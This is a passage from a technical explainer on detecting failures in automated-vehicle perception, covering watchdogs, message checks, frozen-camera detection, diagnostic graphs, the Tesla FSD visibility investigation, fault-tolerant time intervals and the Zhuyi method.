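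The platform specification also prevents one process from sending heartbeats on behalf of another. The monitor ignores a checkpoint from the wrong process and reports a possible security problem. However, this rule does not stop a side thread from sending heartbeats, because the thread belongs to the right process.

Supervision modes let engineers set different limits for different situations, such as start-up and normal driving. If no supervision is active in a mode, the monitor finds no failures and can keep resetting the watchdog. A forgotten setting in a rarely used mode could therefore let a hung detector go unnoticed. Programs can also switch supervision off during operation, for example before the computer goes to sleep. AUTOSAR calls this critical and requires the safety case (the structured argument that the system is acceptably safe) to account for it.

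### The Toyota throttle case

The standard example of a watchdog allegedly missing a stopped task involves an electronic throttle, not a neural network. In September 2007, a 2005 Toyota Camry crashed in Oklahoma after what its driver, Jean Bookout, described as unintended acceleration. Bookout was seriously injured and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died.

At the trial in October 2013, the plaintiffs called Michael Barr, a software expert who had examined Toyota's source code. Barr testified that corrupted memory could stop one of the throttle computer's tasks while the others kept running. This task, publicly known as "Task X", calculated the throttle position and also contained several of the protective functions. The watchdog was reset by a routine that ran at every tick of a hardware timer, so the resets would have continued after Task X stopped. In Barr's view, the watchdog could not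 detect the loss of most of the tasks it was supposed to protect.

A US government inquiry had reached a different conclusion about Toyota's electronics two years earlier. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had asked NASA to examine them, including the software of the 2005 Camry. In a report released in February 2011, NASA identified no electronic fault that could realistically produce the large throttle openings behind the reported high-speed incidents. The safety agency named two mechanical causes, accelerator pedals that stuck and floor mats that trapped them. NASA added that finding no such fault did not clear the system, because no reasonable amount of testing could show that such complex electronics were free of errors.

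Barr argued that NASA had less time and wrongly believed that the processor's main memory could detect and correct errors. The jury found Toyota liable and awarded three million dollars in damages, and the parties settled before it could decide on punitive damages. The verdict does not establish that Task X stopped in Bookout's car, and a stopped task might not have left a trace.

The criticism of the watchdog applies whatever caused the crash. A timer routine that resets the watchdog even when other tasks have stopped has the same weakness as a heartbeat from a side thread. The usual remedy is for every critical task to set a marker when it finishes its work. A monitor resets the watchdog only if all the markers are set, then clears them for the next round.

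### Checking the messages

A working detector does not help if its object lists do not reach the planner. Messages can get lost, arrive late or change on the way, and AUTOSAR uses end-to-end protection against these errors. The sender adds extra information to each message and the receiver checks it, so the protection covers the whole path between them. The errors it detects depend on the chosen variant.

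A sequence counter gives each message a number. If the planner receives 41, 42 and 44, one list is missing, and if it receives 42 twice, something has repeated an old message. A four-bit counter starts again after 16 messages, so it cannot reveal the loss of exactly 16 in a row. At 30 lists a second, such a gap lasts more than half a second, which a timeout can detect.

A checksum is a number that the sender calculates from the content. The receiver repeats the calculation, and a different result shows that the content has changed. The checksum detects only changes made to the list after the sender calculates it. If corrupted weights make the network produce a wrong list, the checksum will still match.

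Where the counter increases matters as much as where the heartbeat starts. If the detector numbers each new list, the counter stops when the detector hangs. If the communication software numbers the messages and keeps resending the last list, the planner receives the old list with a new number each time.

ROS 2, the open-source communication framework on which Autoware runs, can perform some of these checks itself. Its deadline setting sets the longest time allowed between messages on a channel, and ROS 2 notifies both sender and receiver if that time passes without one. Its liveliness setting determines how long a sender can go without signalling that it is still running before ROS 2 treats it as lost.

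Liveliness signals can be automatic or manual. In automatic mode, the communication software can send the signal itself, so the signal may continue after the detector's thread has hung. In manual mode, the detector has to publish a message or call a function, so the signal stops when the detector stops working, provided the call is in the code that does the detection. ROS 2 sets no deadline or liveliness limit by default, so neither check does anything until an engineer configures it.

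*er.autopilot 1.0* (Raji, Caporale and colleagues, 2023) describes how a racing team combined several of these checks in a driverless car that exceeded 270 km/h. At that speed, the car would travel 35 metres during the longest delay in the alive supervision example. A failure detection module compares the timestamps of messages from the rest of the software and raises an error when they stop for too long. It also uses the quality-of-service functions of DDS, the communication standard beneath ROS 2, as a second way to detect that a module has crashed. It checks for sensor values that are NaN or outside a plausible range.

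Each program also checks that its most important inputs, including the car's position and speed, are still arriving. The team calls this "MicroSupervision". The control program can stop the car directly, so some protection remains if the central supervisor fails. If the main planner or a module it depends on fails, the supervisor switches to a simple emergency planner, which extends the last usable path and can steer the car to the inside of the track or into the pit lane.

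Even with these checks, reading all six cameras together with the other sensors sometimes caused lidar data to go missing, or made a lidar fail until Raji and colleagues restarted the system. They considered the lidar more reliable for detecting other cars, so they raced without the cameras.

### Timing the whole chain

The planner can receive old information even if every module meets its deadline. The overheated detector in the previous section, whose lists fall further behind with every picture, would pass both timing checks. It would pass deadline supervision with a maximum of 150 milliseconds because the clock starts only when the detector takes a picture from the queue, and it then needs just 110 milliseconds. It would also pass alive supervision with a reference cycle of one second, ten expected lists and margins of one, because it still delivers at least nine lists per cycle.

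The Android guide includes a check for delays on a single connection. When a program receives an important message, it reports the current time and the time the sender created the data. The health monitor compares the two. The guide suggests a limit of 30 milliseconds for messages within one virtual machine, a software-based computer that shares its hardware with others. In a chain of five connections, all five checks could pass even if the messages spent a total of 150 milliseconds in transit, not counting processing time.

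Applying deadline supervision to the whole chain, with one checkpoint at the camera and one at the planner, would trigger an alarm almost immediately on the Sony Honda computer, even if the chain were healthy. AUTOSAR treats it as an error if the module reaches the first checkpoint twice before it reaches the second, and this computer has about three pictures in progress at any time. AUTOSAR's 2025 release also leaves the status rules for supervision across several processes undefined.

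A better method is to attach the exposure time to the data, as Saito and colleagues do, and subtract it from the current time at the end of the chain. The result includes all processing and waiting time, however many pictures are in progress. The camera and the computer need synchronised clocks, since a 50-millisecond error between them changes the measured age by 50 milliseconds. A list that combines several sensors also needs a measurement time for each one. If it carries only the newest time, a fresh radar measurement can make the list seem current even when the camera picture is a second old.

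The supervisor should calculate the age of the most recent list at fixed intervals, such as every ten milliseconds, using its own clock, rather than only when a new list arrives. The measured age then keeps rising when the detector hangs, when messages get lost and when a queue builds up, so a single limit covers all three faults. The supervisor still needs the individual checkpoints to find out which part is responsible. The measured age stays low, however, if a camera driver gives an old picture a new timestamp, or if the network overlooks a pedestrian in a new picture.

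## Detecting a module that runs but no longer sees

Suppose a car is following a lorry at 50 km/h when the front camera's memory buffer stops receiving new data. The network keeps processing the same picture and detecting the lorry 30 metres ahead. It runs at full rate, sends every heartbeat and misses no deadlines. When the lorry brakes, the object list still shows it 30 metres ahead. Timing checks on the module can't detect this fault, so the supervisor has to examine the data.

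### Frozen pictures

A simple remedy is a counter that the camera raises by one with each exposure. The camera sends the counter with the picture, and every later stage copies the counter and the exposure time to its output. The supervisor compares the counter on each object list with the counter on the previous list. In the Sony Honda computer, which processes roughly every third picture, the counter should rise by about three per list. If the picture freezes, the counter stops, and the supervisor can raise the alarm as soon as a second list arrives with the same count.

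Checking the picture's age reveals the same fault a little later, because the picture must first exceed the age limit. The counter works without synchronised clocks, which the age check needs.

The camera must supply both the counter and the time of exposure. If the driver software adds them when a picture arrives, every repeated picture looks new, and the supervisor has to compare the pictures' contents to detect the repeats.

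Two exposures of a motionless scene are almost never identical. The number of photons reaching each pixel varies at random and the electronics add noise, so at least some of the millions of pixel values change. Two raw pictures that match in every pixel are therefore almost certainly the same picture, even if the car is waiting at a red light. The supervisor can compare checksums of the pictures instead of storing them whole. It should keep the last several checksums, because a camera driver that cycles through four buffers may repeat four old pictures in turn. Separate checksums for strips of the picture also reveal a fault that freezes only part of it.

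The comparison has to use raw pictures, since noise reduction and compression can remove the small differences between successive pictures. A completely overexposed picture can also repeat exactly, because every pixel is at its maximum. An alarm is still justified in that case, because the camera is providing no information.

A damaged connection might add fresh noise to an old picture, so the checksums differ even though the picture is frozen. The supervisor can then compare the picture with the car's movement. At 50 km/h the car moves 46 centimetres in the 33 milliseconds between exposures, so the road surface and nearby parked cars must shift in the picture. If the wheel sensors report 50 km/h and nothing shifts, the picture has probably frozen. This check does not work when the car is stationary and works poorly in fog, where there is little detail to follow. In good visibility it can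 also find dirt on the lens, which stays in place while the rest of the picture moves.

### Known-answer tests

None of these checks involves the network. To test the network during a drive, the computer can periodically feed it a stored picture and compare the output with a result that engineers recorded in advance. Researchers caught silent errors the same way in the neutron-beam experiments.

If the outputs match, the network has produced the right answer for this picture using the current weights and accelerator. The test can reveal corrupted weights, a wrong network version after an update, or an accelerator that returns NaNs. It also exposes a detector that outputs an empty list for every picture, provided the stored picture contains an object.

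The test takes time that the network could spend on the road. If one run takes c and the computer runs a test every T, the tests use a share c/T of the accelerator's time, and a lasting fault can go unnoticed for about T + c. Take a network that needs 20 milliseconds per picture:

- **One test per second** uses 2% of the accelerator's time. A car at 50 km/h can travel 14 metres before the test reveals a fault.
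- **Ten tests per second** use 20% and reduce that distance to less than two metres.

The average load understates how much a test can delay normal processing. If pictures arrive every 33 milliseconds and each takes 20 to process, the module is free for only 13 milliseconds between them. A test picture also takes 20 milliseconds, so it delays the next picture by seven unless the module skips one. The deadline limits have to allow for the delay or the skipped picture.

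Engineers also have to keep the test result away from the planner, or the car will brake for a pedestrian in the stored test picture. Networks that carry information over from earlier pictures need a separate copy of that memory for the test. An accelerator that adds numbers in a different order each time gets slightly different results because of rounding, so the comparison needs a tolerance, which can hide small errors.

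One test picture checks only part of the network. In many networks a neuron outputs zero whenever its input is negative, and its outgoing weights then have no effect on the result. If one of those weights is corrupt, the test still passes. Engineers can use several pictures that activate different neurons, and they can add a checksum over the weights in memory. It makes sense to use both, because the checksum covers every weight but does not show that the accelerator calculates correctly.

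Tests with a stored picture will miss an error that affects only a single camera picture between two tests. They will also miss any fault in the camera, because the stored picture bypasses it. Many image sensors can send a built-in test pattern, which extends the test to the cable and some of the preprocessing but not to the lens. The tests also don't cover unfamiliar scenes, so a network that recognises the pedestrian in the stored picture can still miss a pedestrian in a dark coat on the road.

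### Evidence that the road is free

A known-answer test shows that the detector could respond to a picture a moment ago. When the planner receives an empty object list, it needs evidence that the module has examined the road currently ahead of the car. The module can provide that evidence by reporting free space as well as objects.

A free-space output divides the area ahead into patches and labels each one free, occupied or unknown. A lidar reflection from the road surface 40 metres away shows that nothing blocked the beam. A missing reflection shows very little, because the beam may have hit a dark, poorly reflecting object. A camera network can produce a similar output by labelling the parts of the picture that show road. On a deserted street, a healthy module reports a long free area. A module that has lost its input should report "unknown", which the planner has to treat as closed.

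The label code zero should stand for "unknown" rather than "free", so that a memory buffer full of zeros closes the road to the car instead of showing it as open. The output could also be stuck at "free", so the supervisor should check that free space ends where the map shows a wall.

In most designs, a neural network still estimates free space, and it can mistake a dark coat for asphalt. The method removes the ambiguity of the empty list, but the module's answer can still be wrong.

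The supervisor can also compare the module's output with a detailed map that contains the positions of signs, poles and traffic lights. It uses the car's position to calculate which of these landmarks should be in view, then checks whether the module reports them. Suppose a healthy detector finds each visible sign 90% of the time and five signs should be in view. If the misses were independent, it would miss all five in one of 100,000 such scenes (0.1⁵ = 0.00001). The misses are not fully independent, because one lorry can hide all five signs, so the supervisor should wait for a second group of signs or check for an obstruction before concluding that the module has failed.

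A drop in the distance at which the module detects signs can also indicate a problem. If it normally detects a type of sign at 80 metres and now does so only at 30, visibility has probably fallen or the lens is dirty.

Checking whether the module finds the signs marked on a map is less reliable when the map is out of date, and a country road may have no signs to check for kilometres. If the car works out its position from the same camera, a frozen picture gives a position and landmarks that agree, so the check misses the fault. The position therefore has to come from another source, such as satellite navigation combined with wheel sensors. Finding the signs rules out a blind camera, but it does not prove that the module can find pedestrians.

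### Comparing sensors, modules and moments

If the camera's object list contains a lorry and the lidar's list does not, at least one of them is probably wrong, but two lists alone aren't enough for the supervisor to identify which. Computer scientists have studied since the late 1960s how many comparisons it takes to find faulty processors in a group. Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2021), in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, apply this theory to PerSyS, a supervisor for vehicles.

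PerSyS represents the modules as nodes in a diagnostic graph, where an arrow from one module to another means that the first tests the second. A test returns 0 if the two modules' outputs are consistent and 1 if they are not. The theory assumes that a healthy module's tests are always correct, but a faulty module's tests may fail a healthy module or pass a faulty one.

A graph is κ-diagnosable if the test results always identify every faulty module, as long as no more than κ modules are faulty. For n modules, this is true exactly when three conditions hold:

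1. κ ≤ (n − 1)/2, so the faulty modules are always a minority. Otherwise they could pass one another and fail the healthy ones, and the results would look the same with the roles reversed.
2. At least κ other modules test each module. With fewer testers, all of them could be faulty, and there would be no reliable result for the module they test.
3. For every whole number p from 0 to κ − 1, any group of n − 2κ + p modules tests more than p modules outside the group.

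The third condition is easier to understand from a case where it fails. Suppose two different sets of κ faulty modules could each explain the test results, and p modules belong to both sets. Then n − 2κ + p modules are healthy under both explanations. If these test only the p shared modules, their results fit both explanations. If they test more than p modules, they test at least one that is faulty under one explanation and healthy under the other, and that result rules out one of the explanations.

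Three modules are enough to identify a single faulty one if the camera tests the lidar, the lidar tests the radar and the radar tests the camera. If only the camera is faulty, the lidar's test of the radar passes and the radar's test of the camera fails. The camera's test of the lidar may pass or fail, but no other single fault produces the other two results together.

Antonante and colleagues distinguish four kinds of test. A module can check whether an input is physically possible, such as an acceleration that a car could reach. It can compare the outputs of two other modules. A fusion module can compare its combined estimate with each input. A test can also compare outputs from different moments to detect impossible changes, such as a car jumping 20 metres between two measurements. For this last kind, PerSyS gives each module a separate node for each moment.

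The four nodes of the object detection graph are the object lists from the camera, lidar and radar, and the fused list that combines them. Each test compares two lists and fails if one contains an object that should be in the other sensor's field of view but has no match in the other list. The graph alone is 1-diagnosable, and adding tests between consecutive moments makes it 2-diagnosable. This gain is smaller than it looks because a camera that fails at two consecutive moments counts as two faults.

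The researchers tested this in 40 simulated runs with Apollo driving the car. In 20 of them, an overturned truck blocked the lane, as in a 2020 crash in Taiwan involving a Tesla on Autopilot. Apollo's perception failed to detect the truck in 14 of those runs, and the car crashed each time. PerSyS classed disagreements about the car's own lane as critical and those about other parts of the road as non-critical.

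| Conditions | Correct critical | False critical | False non-critical | Average time from failure to impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, noon | 100% | 0% | 43% | 4.17 s |
| Night | 99.42% | 0.58% | 4.44% | 3.65 s |
| Rain and fog | 91.53% | 8.47% | 49.55% | 4.04 s |
| Traffic | 94.96% | 5.04% | 67.67% | 4.11 s |

The correct and false critical figures are probably shares of the critical alarms, since they add up to 100% in every row. The paper describes the false critical figure as a percentage of tests, but each condition had only ten runs, which can't produce a figure of 0.58%. If the figures are shares of alarms, about one critical alarm in twelve was false in the rain, where Apollo sometimes mistook patches of wet road for obstacles. The table would also not show how many dangerous failures PerSyS missed, although Antonante and colleagues write that PerSyS would have prevented nearly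 all the accidents.

At the simulated car's usual speed of 40 km/h, braking to a stop at 6 metres per second squared takes less than two seconds. The average time to impact was at least 3.65 seconds, so on average the car had enough time to stop. Identifying the faulty modules added little delay, taking no more than five milliseconds in graphs with up to 25 nodes.

Detecting a fault is easier than locating it. In another experiment, the researchers fed the car false GPS readings for 0.1 to 0.4 seconds. PerSyS detected the fault every time, but it correctly identified the faulty parts in only 46% of cases when it used two consecutive moments, and in none when it used a single moment. The false readings had also corrupted the fused position, so there were two faults in a graph that could identify only one. A supervisor needs the fault's location if it is designed to switch off the faulty sensor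 and keep driving, but not if it stops the car after any fault.

All these tests detect a failure only when the sensors disagree. If dense fog blinds both the camera and the lidar, or both miss the same pedestrian, their lists match and every test passes. Letting several networks vote has the same weakness. In the truck runs, the camera failed while other sensors still registered the truck. A car with only cameras would not have had that comparison.

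The tests also need tolerances. Antonante and colleagues suggest that a test might ignore an object that the camera reports with low confidence and the lidar does not report. This prevents false alarms, but the test will occasionally ignore a real object.

### Monitoring the network itself

A supervisor can also look for signs of trouble in the network's own values, without a second sensor. The most obvious value is the confidence attached to each object. A typical classifier calculates a score z for each class it has learned and converts the scores into confidences with the softmax function:

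pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The confidences always add up to one across the classes the network has learned, even if the object belongs to none of them. Suppose a dog runs across the road in front of a network that has learned only "car", "lorry" and "pedestrian". If the scores are 1, 2 and 8, the network reports a pedestrian with 99.7% confidence. In their survey of such monitors, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues conclude that raw confidence scores can't be used to detect failures, because networks can be wrong with high confidence. A detector that misses a pedestrian also has no entry for that pedestrian in its list, and so no confidence to check.

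Other monitors check the activity of neurons inside the network. One method records which neurons in a late layer are active for each training picture, writing 1 for active and 0 for inactive. If the stored patterns for "pedestrian" are 1011 and 1001 and the current object produces 0110, it differs from the nearest stored pattern in three places. A monitor that allows only one difference would raise an alarm. Real layers have hundreds of neurons or more, but the comparison works the same way.

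A related method measures how far the current values are from those seen in training. If f is the list of values for the current picture, μ the average over the training pictures and Σ their covariance matrix, which describes how the values normally vary together, the squared distance is

d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ).

A deviation counts for more if the value in question hardly varied during training. The monitor raises an alarm when d² exceeds a threshold.

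Both methods detect novel images, but the network does not necessarily get those wrong. It may correctly detect the first pink lorry it encounters and miss an ordinary pedestrian on an ordinary street. Ferreira and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should judge monitors by how well they detect wrong outputs rather than unfamiliar inputs.

The cause of the error also affects what the car can do about it. Ferreira and colleagues separate several causes:

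- A **new kind of object**, such as the dog, has no correct label available, so the car can't expect a better answer from the same network.
- **Noise, fog or a sensor defect** degrades the picture of a familiar object. Filtering or a backup sensor may help.
- A **familiar object in an unusual state**, such as an overturned truck, is different again. Ferreira and colleagues write that backup sensors do not help here. That seems right for a spare camera, which would deliver the same unusual picture, but the PerSyS runs suggest that a different type of sensor can help.
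- An **attacker** can alter the scene deliberately, for example by painting lines that the network mistakes for lane markings. Such attacks are also likely to deceive general-purpose monitors.

False alarms limit how far a car can rely on these monitors. Researchers commonly set the threshold so that the monitor accepts 95% of familiar pictures, then report how many unfamiliar ones it catches. This makes methods easy to compare, but the other 5% of familiar pictures trigger false alarms, which at ten pictures a second means one every two seconds on average.

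Requiring three alarms in a row would reduce false alarms to about one every 14 minutes if the errors were independent. But consecutive pictures look alike, so false alarms tend to come in runs, and the real interval would be shorter. A single bad picture would also no longer trigger an alarm.

The rarer the errors, the higher the ratio of false alarms to real ones. Suppose the detector makes a dangerous mistake in one picture in 10,000, and a monitor catches 95% of these mistakes but rejects 5% of the good pictures. It raises more than 500 false alarms for each real one. A car that stopped at every alarm would hardly move, so such a monitor is better used to slow the car down or trigger a second check.

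### Where failure shades into poor performance

Unlike a dead camera, a camera facing a low sun still delivers pictures, but the network may not detect a lorry until it is 20 metres away, instead of the usual 150. That is enough at walking pace but not at 100 km/h, when the car needs 64 metres to stop even if it brakes immediately at 6 metres per second squared. No objective point separates a working module from a failed one, so engineers have to choose a threshold, and the right one depends on what the car is doing.

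A timeout avoids this problem because it only checks whether a list has arrived within 100 milliseconds, which a clock can measure whatever the street looks like. If the clock and timer work reliably, every gap between lists that exceeds the limit triggers an alarm. Engineers can test this and, for a simple watchdog, prove it.

A monitor of the network's output has only a detection rate, measured on a particular set of images. A monitor that catches 95% of errors in foggy scenes may not catch 95% in a dust storm. The errors that matter most are the ones engineers did not anticipate, so the test set probably does not contain them.

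A simpler check of the road might provide a firmer guarantee, but it would make a car brake more than necessary. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a factory robot that must not hit anyone. Its monitor compares the braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle that a laser detects, without needing a neural network. A car using the same rule in traffic would brake for everything the laser detects, including vehicles for which it only needs to slow down slightly. To tell a pedestrian from a vehicle, the monitor would need the kind of classification that made the neural network necessary.

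### The investigation of Tesla's camera monitoring

Tesla's driver assistance system FSD (Full Self-Driving) is an example of this problem on public roads. FSD perceives the road only through cameras, and a human has to supervise it at all times. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it introduced a degradation detection system that is supposed to recognise when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver.

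The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility, to find out how well FSD could "detect and respond appropriately to reduced roadway visibility conditions". On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. By then it had identified nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured, and the number of vehicles concerned had grown from an estimated 2.4 million to 3.2 million.

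NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, Tesla's FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare and airborne dust or fog, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. As far as the documents show, the perception software was still running but had become unreliable, and the monitor that should have detected this did so late or not at all.

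Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal November 2023 crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA has concerns about both versions and is examining six more incidents.

These figures can't provide a detection rate. Investigators start from crashes, so the figures leave out cases in which the monitor warned the driver in time. Some crashes may also be missing, because Tesla described limitations in its data and labelling that NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

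On 2 July 2026, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla for data on two monitors, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". It requested the alarm thresholds and the number of correct alarms, false alarms, missed cases and correct silences for each. NHTSA also asked how many training examples contained fog, glare or dust, so the monitors themselves appear to be trained on examples. If so, a condition that is rare in Tesla's data could cause the driving network and its monitor to fail at the same time, a common-cause failure.

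The regulator asks how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, how long until it alerts the driver, and how much time then remains before FSD disengages. A correct alarm half a second before a collision would count as a success in a table of detection rates, even though it would come too late for any driver to act on.

In the letter, NHTSA also asks Tesla to identify every change since April 2023 that was meant to reduce unnecessary braking or slowing in poor visibility, and to say whether those changes made the system miss more real cases. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asks why Tesla did this and what it knew about the effect on drivers. That effect matters because the driver is the fallback, so detecting a problem helps little if the driver overlooks the alert.

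In April 2025 Tesla announced that "direct photon counting" eliminates the degradation that glare causes. The regulator has asked Tesla to identify the cars with this capability and provide the test results behind it. It has also requested everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 questions, including those on the individual crashes, the alert thresholds and reducing false alarms. The question about the two monitors' detection counts kept its August deadline, but Tesla can ask for its answers to remain confidential. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* describes an engineering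 analysis as the step that typically precedes a recall. In early December 2026, the investigation still appeared to be open, and no recall had been announced.

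## How long perception may be silent, and when to raise the alarm

How long the supervisor can wait for perception output before raising the alarm depends on the car's speed, how hard the car can brake and how far away the nearest obstacle is. Waiting any longer leaves the car too little room to stop, so it hits the obstacle, while a much shorter wait makes the car react to harmless delays.

### The time left before braking is too late

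Suppose a car travelling at speed v loses its perception module just as a stationary obstacle comes into view at distance d. If the brakes slow the car by a metres per second squared, it needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. It can cover the remaining distance at full speed, which takes

t = d/v − v/(2a).

For firm braking at 4.9 metres per second squared, half the acceleration of gravity, this gives:

- **50 km/h, obstacle at 40 metres:** The car needs 20 metres to stop, so it has about 1.5 seconds before it must brake.
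- **100 km/h, obstacle at 100 metres:** The car needs 79 metres to stop, so it has about 0.8 seconds.

The faster car can see two and a half times as far but has only about half the time, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. Slowing down therefore helps a lot. At 80 km/h, with the same 100 metres of view, the car has 2.2 seconds. On a slippery road where the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, the time at 50 km/h falls from 1.5 to 0.6 seconds.

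Within this time, the supervisor has to detect the failure, decide how to react and switch control to a fallback, and then the brakes have to build up pressure. Suppose detection takes 470 milliseconds, the longest delay in the earlier alive supervision example, and the other three steps take 100, 200 and 300 milliseconds. The total is 1.07 seconds. At 50 km/h the car has 0.4 seconds to spare, but at 100 km/h it starts braking 0.3 seconds too late and hits the obstacle at about 33 km/h.

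Faster detection can solve only part of this problem. On the Sony Honda computer, a trajectory is about 300 milliseconds old when it appears and about 400 by the time the next one replaces it. An age limit below 400 milliseconds would therefore cause alarms on a computer that is working normally. With a higher limit, an obstacle that comes into view just after the last good exposure can go unnoticed for more than half of the 0.8 seconds. Engineers can also gain time by keeping a fallback ready to take over or by lowering the car's top speed.

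### The fault-tolerant time interval

ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions, calls the overall limit the fault-tolerant time interval. The 2018 edition defines it as the minimum time from a fault in an electrical or electronic system to a possible hazardous event, according to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024).

*Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) describes the response to a fault as two intervals. The fault detection time interval covers detecting the fault and confirming that it is real, and the fault reaction time interval covers the move to a safe state. Together they form the fault handling time interval, which must be shorter than the fault-tolerant time interval. Spreading a function over many components adds delays. A central computer can reduce these delays, but it is a single point of failure.

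The standard calls for engineers to divide up the interval, but *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) points out that it gives very little guidance on how to do so. The interval's total length is also partly subjective. Engineers can record precisely when a fault occurs, but *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* notes that they currently rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins.

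That choice can change the result greatly. In the 50 km/h example, the car would hit the obstacle after 2.9 seconds if it didn't brake, and it needs 2.8 seconds to brake to a standstill. If an engineer counts the collision as the hazardous event and the standstill as the safe state, less than 0.1 seconds remain for detection and every other step. This limit is far too strict, because the car takes longer to reach the obstacle once it starts braking. A car that met the limit would stop almost 20 metres short. It makes more sense to place the hazardous event at the last moment when full braking can still prevent the collision, which leaves 1.5 seconds.

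The car must also choose its fallback within the interval. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* requires the logic that selects the working channel to complete every step of the switch-over in that time, and to meet ASIL D, the strictest safety level in ISO 26262.

Engineers also have to plan for slow cases instead of average ones. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other physical AI systems, argues that average delay is not enough to judge safety and that engineers must examine the slowest runs and missed deadlines along the whole path from sensor to actuator.

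### Zhuyi and the pictures a scene requires

A fixed time limit does not account for the traffic around the car. Images from the front camera need frequent processing when the car ahead is braking, but images from a side camera facing an empty lane do not. *Zhuyi* (Hsiao, Hari and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for calculating how long the car can take to process each camera's images without causing a collision.

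For each road user nearby, Zhuyi looks for a future moment at which the car satisfies two conditions:

1. **Distance:** d₁ + d₂ ≤ 0.9 s. The car travels d₁ metres while it reacts and d₂ metres while it brakes. The distance s runs from the car's present position to the other road user's predicted position at that moment.
2. **Speed:** v ≤ 0.9 u. By that moment, the car's speed v must be below the other road user's speed u, or zero if the other has stopped.

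The factors of 0.9 are safety margins. Zhuyi assumes braking at 4.9 metres per second squared or 1.1 times the car's current deceleration, whichever is higher.

The reaction time consists of the processing delay l and a confirmation delay, because the perception software waits for several pictures before it accepts a new object as real:

reaction time = l + K(l − l₀)

l₀ is the current processing delay, and K is the number of pictures needed for confirmation. Hsiao and colleagues set K to five. Zhuyi starts with l = 1 second and shortens it in steps of 33 milliseconds until both conditions hold.

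In the 50 km/h example, the safety margin reduces the 40 metres to 36. Braking takes 20 of those metres, so the car has about 1.2 seconds to react. If the current processing delay is 33 milliseconds, the formula gives l ≈ 0.22 seconds, or about 4.5 pictures per second. Confirming the obstacle takes about 0.95 seconds, most of the reaction time. If a module could confirm an obstacle with fewer pictures, the car could tolerate a much longer delay for each one.

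The most urgent road user in a camera's view determines how long the car can wait for a result from that camera. If three road users allow delays of 0.2, 0.5 and 1 second, the car needs a result every 0.2 seconds, or five pictures per second.

A road user may also have several possible paths, each with its own tolerable delay. The paper calls the maximum the most pessimistic choice. That is true of required picture rates, but a cautious system has to choose a low value for the tolerable delay.

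Hsiao and colleagues tested Zhuyi with NVIDIA's driving software in nine simulated scenarios on a three-lane road. They ran the software at fixed rates from 1 to 30 pictures per second and recorded the rate needed to avoid a collision. They also summed Zhuyi's estimates for the front camera and two side cameras at each moment. The last column gives the highest total as a share of the 90 pictures per second that three cameras produce.

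| Scenario | Speed | Rate needed to avoid a collision | Zhuyi's highest estimate for one camera | Highest total for three cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead leaves the lane and reveals an obstacle | 32 km/h | 2 | 4–7 | 12% |
| The same at higher speed | 64 km/h | 6 | 6.5–11.7 | 36% |
| Car cuts in | 113 km/h | Below 1 | 3.9–7.3 | 12% |
| Car cuts in closely | 97 km/h | 3 | 4.4–6.9 | 10% |
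| Car cuts in closely on a bend | 64 km/h | 3 | 4.6–7.1 | 12% |
| Car ahead, 50 metres away, brakes to a stop | 113 km/h | Below 1 | 2–8 | 36% |
| Traffic in front and to the side, version 1 | 64 km/h | Below 1 | 1 | 3% |
| Version 2 | 64 km/h | Below 1 | 2–3.4 | 8% |
| Version 3 | 97 km/h | Below 1 | 2–6.6 | 11% |

The ranges come from runs at different fixed rates, each averaged over ten repetitions. Zhuyi's estimates were always higher than the rate needed, though in one case only slightly (6.5 against 6). Hsiao and colleagues conclude that a car could stay safe while processing 36% or fewer of the pictures that a 30-per-second system does.

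This is a saving in total computing, so it doesn't mean the front camera can always skip two pictures out of three. The total peaked at 32 pictures per second. If the side cameras needed only one or two each, as in quiet side lanes, the front camera must briefly have needed almost 30. The averages in the table don't show such peaks.

Zhuyi can also monitor perception during a drive. If the module processes fewer pictures than Zhuyi requires, the car can activate a backup, switch off less important functions or give the affected camera more computing time. However, the formula does not separately allow time for switching to a fallback or building up brake pressure, and it depends on correct predictions of how other road users will move.

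The most serious gap is that Zhuyi calculates the limit from the perceived scene, which a failed module can no longer supply. If the module misses a pedestrian, Zhuyi leaves that pedestrian out of its calculation and may report that a low rate is enough. Hsiao and colleagues leave hidden and undetected objects to future work.

If the perception module stops producing output, a supervisor could keep using the last time limit that Zhuyi calculated, but that limit accounts only for road users already in view. It would be safer to calculate a second limit for a possible obstacle just beyond the area known to be clear, and use the shorter of the two. Beside a row of parked vans, the distance known to be clear may be shorter than the car's braking distance, in which case the car has to slow down before any fault occurs.

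### One late picture or two in a row

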